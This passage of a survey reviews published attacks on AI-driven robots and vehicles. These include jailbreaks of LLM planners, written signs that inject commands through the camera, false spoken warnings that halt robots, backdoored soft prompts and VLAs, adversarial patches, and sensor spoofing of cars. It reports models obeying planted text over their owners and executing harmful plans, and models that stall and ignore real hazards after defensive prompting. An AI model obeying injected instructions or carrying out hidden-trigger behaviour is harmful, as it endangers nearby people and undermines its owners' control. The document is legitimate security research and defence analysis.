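Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training consists mostly of ordinary language, so models have learned to refuse in sentences but not in code. That seems plausible, and it would make this flaw easier to fix than the other two. A controller could discard any plan that comes with a refusal. The researchers tested a more general check, which compares the meaning of the speech with that of the plan. On Llava-1.5, a small open model, it cut this attack's success rate from 36% to 21%. The rewording attack's success rate barely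 changed, falling from 60% to 58%. This makes sense, since a model that hasn't noticed the harm will accept the request in both its speech and its plan.

The main test used 277 harmful requests and counted how often the model produced the harmful action:

| Model | Plain request | Role-play | Refusal in words only | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
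| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |

These results are for plans, but the researchers also connected GPT-4-turbo to two real laboratory arms, a UR3e and a myCobot. The arms physically carried out 68.57% of the harmful requests under attack, compared with 22.85% of those made without an attack. The same model's plans averaged 71%, and with 35 requests per attack, a difference that small means very little. This suggests that hardly anything in this set-up stopped the arms from carrying out a harmful plan once the model had produced it.

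GPT-4o was harder to attack than the older models, but each attack still worked about half the time. The RoboPAIR and BadRobot results are from 2024 and cover planners of the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o generation. Researchers have since retested both attacks on systems with guardrails. The original figures are good evidence that chatbot safety training didn't carry over to robots at the time, but they don't reliably indicate how often the same attacks would work on a planner built on a 2026 model.

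### Signs that give orders

Having a trustworthy user doesn't protect a robot if its planner also follows instructions that appear in its surroundings. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put readable signs where a robot's camera would see them. The attacker never touches or speaks to the robot, but knows its task and system prompt and can practise on the same model.

A sign with sensible wording often fails. In one driving test, GPT-4o ignored a sign that told it to proceed through a crossing full of pedestrians, then obeyed the same word in different colours. CHAI therefore searches for wording and appearance together. A language model proposes short phrases, tries them on the target and collects the promising ones in a list. An optimiser then samples many combinations of phrase and colour, keeps those that work best and draws its next samples from similar ones. It is looking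 for the sign *π* that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\, f(p,\, g(I_i; \pi)) = y_i \,\right]$$

Here *I* with index *i* is one of *n* camera images, *g* adds the sign to the image, *p* is the robot's text prompt, *f* is the model's answer, and *y* is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 when the model gives that answer. The best sign is the one that produces the attacker's answer in the most images.

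Optimising a sign over many images matters because an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. On the rooftop task in the table below, signs that Burbano and colleagues tailored to a single image fooled GPT-4o 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new ones. A sign optimised over many images fooled it about 71% of the time on new ones.

The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's preferred answer on images the optimiser had not used. InternVL2.5 8B is a small open model.

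| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone picks a rooftop for an emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| A drone looks for a particular police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| A car chooses its next manoeuvre | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL makes many of these mistakes even without the sign, so the sign raises its error rate by only about 18 percentage points in the driving task. GPT-4o almost never makes them without the sign, which raises its error rate by about 80 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, a more capable model can be a worse choice here, at least until it also learns whose written instructions to follow.

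Those tests used still images, but the team also ran the landing task in a drone simulator, where the camera's view changes as the drone descends. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

They then printed the signs and tested them on a small robot car in a laboratory, with another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o produced the command to go forward for 4.28% of the photos from the car's camera without a sign, 87.76% with the sign on the other vehicle and 92.50% with the sign off to the side. For InternVL the figures were 17.40%, 54.29% and 42.14%. These results show that the attack still works with printed signs, poor light and a real lens. They don't show that the car would have crashed, since they measure commands rather than collisions and a working car could have a separate brake for obstacles.

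In explaining one such decision, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. But it gave more weight to the paper sign, which it treated as evidence that going forward was safe.

### A wall the robot obeys more readily than its owner

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, tested a broader range of harm, including injuring people or pets, breaking things and invading privacy. They ran the tests in simulated homes, without a physical robot, and added the text digitally to the robot's camera images. The user gave no instruction, so any harmful plan had to come from the text. GPT-4o judged whether each of 3,957 attacks had succeeded.

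The best attack worked 75% of the time on Qwen3-VL, 59% on GPT-4o, 56% on Gemini 2.0, 32% on DeepSeek-VL2, 30% on GLM-4.5 and 21% on Claude 3.5. Whether the words were on the wall, the floor, a table or the camera lens made little difference. With unpolished text, Qwen3-VL complied 29% of the time when Li and colleagues gave it harmful instructions directly, and 57% when they wrote the same kind of instruction into the room. The model seems to have screened text in its surroundings less strictly than requests from users, when it should do the opposite.

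The low attack success rates are probably due in part to poor planning, so some of the apparent resistance would disappear as planners improve. The researchers also measured how often each model could plan an ordinary household task with no attack. DeepSeek-VL2 succeeded on 12% of these tasks, Claude 3.5 on 22% and Qwen3-VL on 60%. A planner that can't work out how to put a cup in the fridge may also fail to work out how to smash it. Poor planning can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.0 planned only 25% of ordinary tasks and 56% of the attacks on it still succeeded.

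Other signs made robots neglect their real work. With these in view, GPT-4o's success at ordinary tasks fell from 53% to 13%. (The paper calls this a drop of 56.60%, but its own figures give about 75%.)

In 2026 the vendor VicOne gave its own demonstration with a flyer. In a vendor's demonstration, the vendor picks the robot, the flyer and the conditions, so the result can show that an attack is possible but provides little evidence of how often it would work on a robot that someone else had set up.

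Burbano and colleagues object to making robots ignore writing as a defence, because this would remove much of the reason for using these models. A self-driving car has to obey a road worker holding up a sign, even though it has no way to check the worker's identity. A household robot could accept orders only from the people who live there, but it would still need to read labels. It is difficult to make a robot read a sign as information without also taking it as an order, especially on roads, where many signs are both.

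### False alarms

An attacker who only wants the robot to stop can exploit its caution instead. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studied short false warnings spoken near the robot, such as an order to stop or a report that a motor is overheating. The model has learned to heed warnings, so it stops. The attacker needs no jailbreak because the robot should stop if the warning is true.

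The study used newer models than the others, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-Nano, but no physical robots. The researchers gave each model a computer-generated picture of a room, a task and a transcript of what the robot's microphone had supposedly picked up, then recorded which of 25 actions it chose. When instructed to trust what they heard, the models stopped in an average of 67.6% of trials with the five most effective warnings, ranging from 45% for InternVL3.5 to 84% for Qwen3-VL. Weaker warnings stopped them far less often.

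A false report of a spill on the floor rarely worked, presumably because the camera showed a dry floor, but a false report of an overheating motor worked better, since no picture could disprove it. Three different warnings in a row stopped Qwen3-VL in 90% of trials, while one warning repeated three times stopped it in only 43%. Steinberg and Gal think that the models treat different warnings as independent sources, although they all come from one loudspeaker. In safety engineering, it is sensible to trust two sensors that agree more than one, but this rule fails when the same person controls both.

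Telling the models to distrust all audio cut the average rate of stops to 11.7%, but it also left all four responding to fewer than 7% of real hazards, with GPT-5-Nano responding to only 0.6%. Telling them to act only on registered voices reduced stops much less. They still stopped in 57.8% of trials because a written transcript doesn't identify the speaker.

The drop in stops overstates how much the instruction to distrust audio helped. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it paused its work to acknowledge the warning and explain that it would ignore it. The model also stalled often when nobody was attacking it, and Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 percentage points of the disruption to the false warnings.

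Safety training does not appear to cause this weakness, at least in Qwen3-VL. A version with its safety training removed stopped about as often as the original (14.5% versus 13.8% of the time across all the warnings and defences). Steinberg and Gal conclude that the weakness comes from a general tendency to follow instructions.

The trade-off looks close to unavoidable for a model that receives only the transcript, because a true warning and a false one can consist of the same words. A robot could avoid it if software checked the speaker's voice before the words reached the planner, or compared a report of an overheating motor with the motor's temperature sensor. Steinberg and Gal recommend changes of this kind but didn't test any. Until such a check works, false stops are probably the better error for a slow household robot, because it can simply stand still.

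Steinberg and Gal concede that a person close enough to play a recording could often block the robot's path or unplug it instead. They describe a more serious scenario, which they did not test, in which an attacker inside an online speech-recognition service inserts the same false warning into the transcripts of a whole fleet.

### A planner with a hidden trigger

The remaining attacker tampers with the planner before the owner receives it. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference, planted a backdoor without changing the language model. In the setup they attacked, many robots share one large model on a server, and each robot has a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts the model to its job. A café might buy a soft prompt for making coffee, and whoever supplies the training examples or runs the training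 can plant the backdoor in it.

The attacker first uses an optimiser to find trigger words that steer the model especially well towards a harmful plan. The attacker then mixes examples containing those words into the normal training data and trains the soft prompt *θ* on both at once:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(F_\theta(x),\, y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L(F_\theta(x_{\text{trig}}),\, y_{\text{bad}})\right]$$

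*F* is the planner with its soft prompt, and *L* measures how far its plan is from the plan the trainer wants. The first term rewards a good plan *y* for an ordinary request *x*. The second rewards the harmful plan when the request contains a trigger. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because the first term keeps the robot making good coffee when there is no trigger.

In a simulated household, one made-up trigger word made the robot's planner generate steps to cut the user's hand in 100% of trials. Al Nahian and colleagues also made a real mobile robot with an arm carry out malicious behaviour in their laboratory, but this controlled demonstration is weaker evidence that the attack works reliably than the simulated trials are. A newer language model wouldn't necessarily prevent the attack, because the attacker corrupts the part that the robot's supplier adds, not the model itself.

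Researchers tested as many as 20 trigger words in one planner, partly to get past existing defences. Some defences look for a single word with an unusually strong link to one bad output, while others try to reconstruct the trigger from traces left by training. Both are harder when the attacker spreads the effect over many words. The attacker can also switch words between attacks so that no single odd word recurs in the robot's records.

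The attack also requires someone to tamper with the training and later get a trigger word into a request. A person who can already speak to the robot might find a jailbreak easier. But a backdoor lets the attacker choose the harmful plan in advance and rehearse it before the robot is delivered. Training a planner to refuse more requests may not help much either, because whoever trains the soft prompt can train it to override the refusal.

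## Can the models that turn camera images into movement be made to fail?

A VLA usually turns an image and an instruction into movement without writing a plan. An attacker who distorts the image or slightly changes the wording can therefore redirect the robot without producing a suspicious plan that a filter could catch. Researchers have done this to many open VLAs in simulation and to several on laboratory arms. The robot usually fails its task, and few of the studies measured whether anyone nearby would have been hurt.

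### From image to movement

A VLA controlling a single arm usually outputs seven numbers at each step: three for how far to move the hand along each axis, three for how far to turn it about each axis, and one for whether to open or close the gripper. Models produce these numbers in different ways, which changes what an attacker has to do.

OpenVLA, a free model from 2024 that appears in most of the studies below, divides the range of each number describing a movement into small bins, called action tokens. It picks one token for each number, much as a chatbot picks its next word. The model gives every token a probability, so an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to pixels or letters would raise the probability of a chosen movement. Attacks designed for chatbots work on OpenVLA with few changes.

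Other VLAs, such as π0 and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, use a flow model, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a smooth sequence of movements. Diffusion models work similarly. With both, the attacker has no single token to target, and the same image can lead to slightly different movements each time. Some attackers therefore treat the model as a black box and only observe what it does.

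This doesn't seem to protect the model much. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) attacked nine open models in simulation by altering their instructions. The average attack success rate was 93.6% for the three models that use action tokens and 94.3% for the five that generate continuous movements. The ninth, VLA-0, writes its movements as text and had the lowest rate, 82.8%. It combined eight predictions for each movement, which may have made it a little harder to redirect.

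Many VLAs also plan several movements at once and carry out some of them before using a new image. In these tests, OpenVLA used a new image after every movement, π0.5 after every five, and SmolVLA, a small open model, after every ten.

### Computing a patch

To design an adversarial patch, an attacker looks for the pattern that pushes the robot's movements as far as possible from the correct ones, however the camera happens to see it:

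$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P}\; \mathbb{E}_{v,\,c}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\| f(R(x_t, p, v, c),\, w) - a_t \right\|^{2}\right]$$

*p* is a pattern, and *P* is the set of patterns that the attacker can print at the chosen size. *xₜ* is the camera image at time step *t*, out of *T* steps. *R* adds the pattern to that image as it would look from viewpoint *v* in lighting *c*. *f* is the VLA, *w* is the instruction, and *aₜ* is the movement the robot would make without the pattern. The double bars measure the difference between that movement and the one the robot makes with the pattern, and 𝔼 averages over viewpoints and lighting. The starred *p* is the pattern with the largest average difference. An attacker who wants a particular movement replaces *aₜ* with that movement and looks for the pattern with the smallest average difference instead.

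As with CHAI's signs, the averaging matters because the view keeps changing while the printed pattern stays the same.

With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which way to change each pixel. Without it, the attacker can try many slightly different patterns, see which ones bring the robot's movements closer to the attack's goal, and shift the pattern toward those. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 205,000 queries per patch by default.

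A weakness of the formula is that its images often come from recordings of the robot working normally. Once the patch takes effect, the arm goes somewhere else, and the patch has to keep working on camera images that the attacker never used.

### How small errors add up

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a patch adds a 5 mm error to every movement, always to the left. If nothing corrects it, the hand is 20 cm off after 40 steps, which is enough to miss the cup and hit whatever is beside it. But a policy that can see its hand drifting may steer back:

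$$e_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \alpha^{K-1-k}\, b$$

Here *b* is the 5 mm error added at each step, *α* is the share of an existing offset that remains after the next step, and *e_K* is the offset after *K* steps. Without correction, *α* is 1 and the offset reaches 200 mm after 40 steps. If the policy removes a fifth of the offset at every step, *α* is 0.8 and the offset levels off at 25 mm, which a wide gripper might tolerate.

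The patch can also interfere with this correction, because the policy needs the same camera to detect the drift. Long gaps between images help the attacker too, since a robot that makes ten movements per image drifts 5 cm before it can respond.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues use a sum of the same form, with a different error at each step, to bound how far a redirected robot can end up from the attacker's goal. If offsets grow on their own (*α* above 1), as when a knocked cup rolls away, the earliest errors matter most.

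Some evidence suggests that correction helps in practice. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a patch on OpenVLA in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Under attack, the robot failed 73.8% of a group of short, tightly constrained tasks and 86.6% of the long ones. They suggest that the robot corrected small errors in the short tasks before finishing them.

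Ordinary failures account for part of that gap. In tests by Han and colleagues, OpenVLA failed 15.3% of the same short tasks and 46.3% of the long ones with no patch in view. A fairer measure is the share of would-be successes that the attack ruins:

$$L = 1 - \frac{s_{\text{attack}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

The two *s* terms are the success rates with and without the attack. By this measure, the patch caused about 69% of the short tasks and 75% of the long ones to fail. The long tasks were still affected more, but the gap is half the size.

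### Failure, freezing and steering

Task failure is the easiest goal for an attacker because almost any large error is enough. Taowen Wang and colleagues introduced patches that cause such failures in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2025. When Han and colleagues re-ran the attack with white-box access, one type of patch made OpenVLA fail every simulated task. When Wang and colleagues re-ran it using only the first 30 camera frames of each task, the same type of patch caused failures in about 59% of runs. The two teams also allowed different amounts of computing, but an attacker who can't see the whole task in advance is probably at a real disadvantage.

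These figures are a poor measure of danger. LIBERO checks whether the bowl ended up in the right place, so an arm that gently misses the bowl and an arm that sweeps it off the table both count as failures.

FreezeVLA, another 2025 attack, is meant to make the robot stop responding to its instructions. In tests by Han and colleagues, it made OpenVLA fail 95.4% of tasks. That figure, too, measures how often the robot left a task unfinished, rather than how often its arm froze.

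Steering the robot towards a chosen movement takes more control. Jones and colleagues (2025) adapted a chatbot attack that searches for text to add to the instruction. With it, they got OpenVLA to make a chosen movement and keep making it over many steps as the camera image changed. The attack suits a model with action tokens because the attacker can target a movement in the same way as a word.

But repeating one movement doesn't accomplish much, because even putting a bowl somewhere requires a robot to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release in the right order. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore set a harder goal. Their attacker has to make the robot complete a different task by changing a few characters of the instruction before the robot starts, without mentioning the new task. In their main example, the robot is told to put a bowl on the stove and puts it on a plate instead.

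The search compares each altered instruction with the owner's instruction and with one that openly asks for the attacker's task. It gives higher scores to alterations that make the robot move as if it had received the attacker's request. It then runs the best candidates and uses the images the robot sees along the way to score the next round. This addresses the weakness of recorded images, because the new images show where the attack actually takes the robot.

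The attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of cases, depending on the model, and usually needed two to six character changes. The researchers included only cases in which the model could do both the original task and the attacker's, so ordinary failures don't inflate these figures.

In the simulator, the search for a wording and the final test used the same scene and starting position. The results therefore show how often an attacker who can rehearse the exact situation will find a wording that works. The same wording might fail in a different scene.

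The test on a real SO-100, a small tabletop arm, was more demanding in this respect because the objects shifted by up to a few centimetres between trials. Success at the original task collapsed under the altered wording, in 15 trials per condition on each of three models. However, the researchers had searched for that wording on the same arm, with a person standing by to stop the arm.

Somebody who can rewrite the instruction could also just ask for the plate, but the subtler attack would look like a typing mistake to a person or filter checking the instruction. It seems to work by damaging one important word. When the researchers restored π0.5's normal internal representation of the destination word, the first movements no longer resembled the attacker's task. Doing the same for ordinary words such as "put" had little effect.

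### What a stranger with a printer could do

A stranger usually can't edit the owner's instructions but may be able to leave an object where the robot's camera will see it. The stranger probably won't know exactly how the robot will move, may not have a copy of its model, and would prefer an object that nobody will remove.

Wang and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the robot's movements. Their attacker watches only the start of a task, then places one fixed patch for the rest of it. The patch draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and changes the path of the robot's hand. The team printed the patch as an 18 cm square, stood it facing the camera, and tested OpenVLA on a commercial ROKAE arm in a laboratory. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

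This is the clearest real-robot result for a patch, but the attacker still needs information from inside the model, and a large printed square is easy to notice. The real-arm test also didn't include a harmless square for comparison. In simulations by Han and colleagues, an ordinary picture in the camera's view raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%. Distraction may therefore explain some of the ROKAE arm's drop in performance, but probably not most of it.

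Han and colleagues worked on the other two problems. Their method, DURA, searches for changes to an ordinary picture and uses an image generator to keep it looking natural. The black-box version needs only the movement the model outputs for each image. In simulation, it raised the failure rate to 86.0% on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST, a version of π0 that uses action tokens. The harmless picture alone accounted for about a quarter of the increase on OpenVLA but caused few extra failures on π0-FAST.

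The paper also reports a 79.3% failure rate for "physical" patches on OpenVLA, but those tests took place in the simulator too. The team had computed the patches with a version of the model trained on real-world images, so the result is better read as evidence that a patch can survive a change of training data. In a test on a real Franka arm, the arm stopped when the team put the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. That is good evidence that the patch caused the stop, but the test covered only one task and provides no success rate.

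Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put their pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 cm and placed it at random positions in the workspace. They call the pattern universal because it works across 13 tasks and two models, π0 and the diffusion-based VLA RDT. Finding it took about a week on a powerful graphics processor. The ball was less effective than the patches, but it also worked on a real two-armed Aloha robot. The detailed results show that more than 80% of the effect seen in simulation carried over to the real robot, though one sentence in the paper misreports this figure as the fall in real-world success.

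The table converts these results to success rates, rounded to whole numbers. Wang and colleagues give no clean rate for the simulator, so the first row uses the one from Han and colleagues.

| Attack | Model | Attacker's access | Simulated success, clean → attacked | Real-robot success, clean → attacked | Real trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch computed from the opening frames | OpenVLA | Model internals | 77% → 19% | 72% → 12%; 58% → 8% | 50 |
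| Natural-looking patch | OpenVLA | Queries | 77% → 14% | Demonstration only | No rate given |
| Natural-looking patch | π0-FAST | Queries | 86% → 0% | No rate given | No rate given |
| Patterned ball, tidy table | π0 | Queries | 75% → 36% | 60% → 28% | Not given |
| Patterned ball, tidy table | RDT | Queries | 57% → 26% | 43% → 18% | Not given |
| Altered wording | π0.5 | Queries | 100% → 2%, on tasks it could do | Sharp fall | 15 |

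A low clean success rate can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. The failure rate under attack includes tasks the robot would have failed anyway, but the drop in success can be small simply because the robot rarely succeeded to begin with. In cluttered, badly lit scenes, π0 succeeded 35% of the time without the ball and 2% with it. That drop of about 33 percentage points is smaller than the 39-point drop on a tidy table, but the ball prevented about 95% of would-be successes in the clutter and only about half on the tidy table. Yang and colleagues didn't test a plain ball, so some of this effect may come from adding another object to a crowded scene.

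There is weaker evidence that an attacker with no access to the robot's model could make it fail. Such an attacker would have to compute a patch on a model they can download and hope that it also works on the target. UPA-RFAS, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, is designed to produce patches that transfer in this way. When Han and colleagues tried it on π0-FAST, the robot failed 26.0% of tasks, compared with 20.8% for a harmless picture and 14.5% with neither in view. Han and colleagues are a rival team, and the method's inventors might have achieved a higher failure rate. The patterned ball doesn't show whether an attacker without access could succeed, because its makers used both target models to design it.

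### Planted triggers

An attacker who supplies the model can avoid most of these difficulties. VLAs can be backdoored, like the planners in the previous section. The trigger can be an object in the camera's view, and the result is a movement rather than a written plan.

BadVLA (2025) plants a backdoor in two stages. The attacker first trains the vision part of the model so that images containing the trigger produce internal signals very different from those of normal images. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest on normal tasks. The robot learns to act on normal signals but not on those the trigger produces, so it fails when the trigger appears. In simulation, the attack worked nearly every time and barely reduced normal performance. DropVLA (2025) aims to trigger a single movement, such as opening the gripper, at a moment the attacker chooses. This may be more useful to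 an attacker than making the robot move erratically, and the owner could easily mistake a dropped glass for an accident.

Because a backdoor is learned during training, its trigger doesn't have to overcome what the model has learned, as a patch does. The trigger can be an everyday object with no odd pattern, which makes it easier to hide. An attacker could plausibly get the access this requires. For their SO-100 tests, Puthumanaillam and colleagues started from three existing models and trained each on 1,000 demonstrations. A small robot company might do the same with a downloaded model, and would have no easy way to check what else that model had learned.

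### Models that also predict the future

A world action model predicts what the camera will see next as well as what the robot should do. *JailWAM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models in simulation and found little sign that a model that can predict a collision will avoid it.

Their attack uses a language model to write many instructions that describe dangerous movements. For each one, the robot's model plans a path, software draws the path as a chart, and a small vision model rates the danger. Only the instructions that look dangerous go on to a full simulation, and people judge the results. In a comparison on 100 instructions, this screening cut simulations from 100 to 21 but found only 17 of the 23 unsafe cases. Most of the missed paths looked safe on the chart but became unsafe once the robot started reacting to what it saw.

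| Model | Type | Unsafe runs, normal instruction | Unsafe runs, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | World action model | 1.6% | 84.2% |
| Light-WAM | World action model | 1.6% | 71.2% |
| Image-WAM | World action model | 1.1% | 70.2% |
| X-WAM | World action model | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 2.0% | 79.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | World action model | 0.6% | 46.5% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 0.8% | 5.0% |

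"Unsafe" here includes collisions and wild swings, but also a robot getting stuck or repeating its movements. All of the unsafe runs for Cosmos-Policy and π0.5 were of this milder kind. The attack is a jailbreak only in a loose sense, since the instructions openly describe a dangerous movement and the robot may just be doing what it was told. As with RoboPAIR, the result matters mainly where people can give the robot instructions but shouldn't have full control of it.

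The 5.0% for π0.5 is far below the 97.5% that the same model showed under altered wording. Liu and colleagues wrote their instructions for LingBot-VA and reused them on π0.5 in a different simulator, while Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for wordings that worked on π0.5 itself. The two attacks had different goals and measures of success, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a low score against attacks written for another model is little evidence of how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

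### Making a robot dog fall

Walking robots use a different kind of learned policy, which reads the joint angles, the body's tilt and a command such as "forward at one metre per second", and adjusts the joints many times a second. Engineers usually train it in simulation with random pushes and sensor noise, and the robots can then recover from being kicked or slipping on ice. Random testing may still miss a rare sequence of events that would make the robot fall.

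Fan Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second network to find sequences of small disturbances that make a robot fall. It could push the robot, change its commands or add errors to its sensor readings, all within set limits, and it earned a reward when the robot fell. Timing matters a lot, because a light push while one foot is in the air and the body is already leaning can topple a robot that would withstand a hard push when it was steadier. They found that some of the most robust controllers of the time failed under these sequences, both in simulation and on a real ANYmal robot dog. They also used the sequences to retrain the controller.

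A stranger is unlikely to manage a series of precisely timed pushes. Falsifying the joint sensor readings would require access to the robot's software, and an attacker with that access could probably just switch off the motors. It is more practical to attack through the commands. An attacker who has taken over the remote control, as researchers did with several commercial robots, could send a series of commands that are each within the normal range, so checking each command separately would not catch them. A fall by a 40-kilogram humanoid could injure someone as well as break the robot.

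### From open models to commercial ones

None of the VLA studies above attacked a closed commercial policy. Researchers choose open models because they can download them, run thousands of simulated tasks and let others check the results. Much of the evidence on patches also comes from two models that date from 2024, OpenVLA and π0.

Closed policies probably have similar weaknesses, because the attacks work on models with different designs, including ones released by companies that build robot AI, such as π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1. Models that perform better haven't been much more resistant. In the tests with altered wording, π0.5 completed 94% of ordinary tasks and OpenVLA 77%, yet the attack worked slightly more often on π0.5. Closed models have probably learned from more data, but more data alone doesn't seem to have reliably protected the open models. For reliable protection, the makers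 of closed models would also have to train or test them against attackers.

Keeping a model secret makes the attacker's work harder. The black-box patch needs about 205,000 queries, and the researchers could feed edited images straight into the model. Someone who bought a closed robot and could only hold patterns up to its camera, at ten seconds a try, would need more than three weeks without a break. In one test, cutting the queries per update to a sixteenth reduced the share of tasks the robot failed from 100% to 49%. But researchers have gained root access to robots they bought, and an attacker who did the same might be able to copy the model or feed it images directly. If the model runs in a data centre, the attacker could try sending it altered images from their own robot, although the maker might notice the traffic.

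A commercial robot may also have several cameras, speed limits and separate collision checks that the laboratory arms lacked. In the tests, the patterned ball was about half as effective when only one of the three cameras could see it. Tests on an open model therefore give a fair idea of what a well-resourced attacker could do to the learned part of a commercial robot, but a poor estimate of how often a stranger's printed picture would work on the whole machine. The maker is best placed to measure that, because it already has the access an outside attacker would spend weeks trying to get.

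## What happens when attackers target the sensors of cars and drones in the field?

Cars and drones have spent far longer outside laboratories than robots that run on VLAs, so they give a better idea of how often published sensor attacks work on a complete machine. Most of the sign-altering attacks that fooled research models failed on commercial cars, although a few worked every time. Anyone can stop a robotaxi simply by standing in front of it. In Ukraine, both armies attack each other's drones every day. Jamming has stopped many, and each side has responded with drones that don't depend on radio signals.

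### Altered stop signs

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and caused a research model to classify it as a speed limit sign. Unlike the written commands in CHAI, the stickers contained nothing a person would read as an order. The result became famous, but the model wasn't used in any car on sale. Over the next few years, researchers published more sign attacks but rarely tested them on commercial cars.

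Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercial cars from recent model years. They say only that the four come from a list of five that includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. One car could read both stop signs and 25 mph signs, and the other three could read one kind each, making five pairs of car and sign.

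The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign, including the 2018 method. Carmakers keep their models secret, so the team used two free models to compute the stickers and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. Three attacks, two free models and five pairs gave 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park.

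Twenty-eight combinations failed in all three runs, and the other two succeeded in all three. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly tested attacks built for one research model on another. The published rates poorly predicted which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the 2018 method, at 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

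Some of the 28 may not be complete failures, because an attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. "Success" meant only that the car didn't display the sign to its driver, who could still see it through the windscreen. Missing a sign is more dangerous in a car that drives itself, though a robotaxi may also have a stored map that marks the junction.

### How a car's memory changes the result

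Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory until they pass it, which may be one reason for the failures. They showed each car an unaltered sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign, whereas ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the camera could detect the sign, because one correct reading is enough. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, the attack has to work only once. Suppose the camera gets *n* chances to read the sign and the attack fools it with probability *q* each time, independently:

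$$P_{\text{hide}} = q^{\,n}$$

The chance of faking a sign follows the earlier formula for at least one success in *n* tries. With five tries and *q* = 0.5, hiding the sign works about 3% of the time and faking one works about 97% of the time. Real camera frames resemble each other, so the tries aren't independent and the gap is probably smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for memory, some with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

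Memory doesn't fully explain these results, though, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and both successful attacks hid a stop sign from a car that had it. Differences between the cars' models may matter more. Wang and colleagues also didn't try fake signs on the four cars, although by their own reasoning fake signs should be the easier attack.

### False and missing laser echoes

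Many self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The sensor fires a pulse and times the echo. Because light travels at a known speed *c*, an echo that takes time *t* comes from a distance of

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

If a lidar's laser pulse echoes back after 200 billionths of a second, the surface it hit is 30 metres away. If an attacker's laser sends a false echo after 100 billionths of a second, the surface appears to be 15 metres away. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that this kind of spoofing is hard to detect because the attacker uses the same physical channel as the sensor and tampers with nothing inside the car.

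An attacker can also erase real objects by firing pulses much faster than the lidar does, so false echoes swamp the true ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the result as close to random noise, from which software can't recover the scene. The paper proposes recovering the scene from the sensor's raw signal, before the lidar reduces it to a set of points.

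The attacker still has to hit a small sensor on a moving car. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), spoofing requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous interaction with the sensor. Some newer lidars also vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern. *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that these features make it harder to insert a chosen false object, but that researchers have found ways to erase objects without matching the lidar's timing.

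Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a laser system that automatically stays aimed at a moving target. They used it to spoof the lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away. They also attacked a vehicle running Autoware, a free self-driving program, but for safety they tested making objects disappear from its lidar data at only 5 km/h, on a private road at night. A well-equipped team can therefore spoof the lidar at ordinary city speeds, but the tests don't establish how often a complete self-driving car would crash at those speeds.

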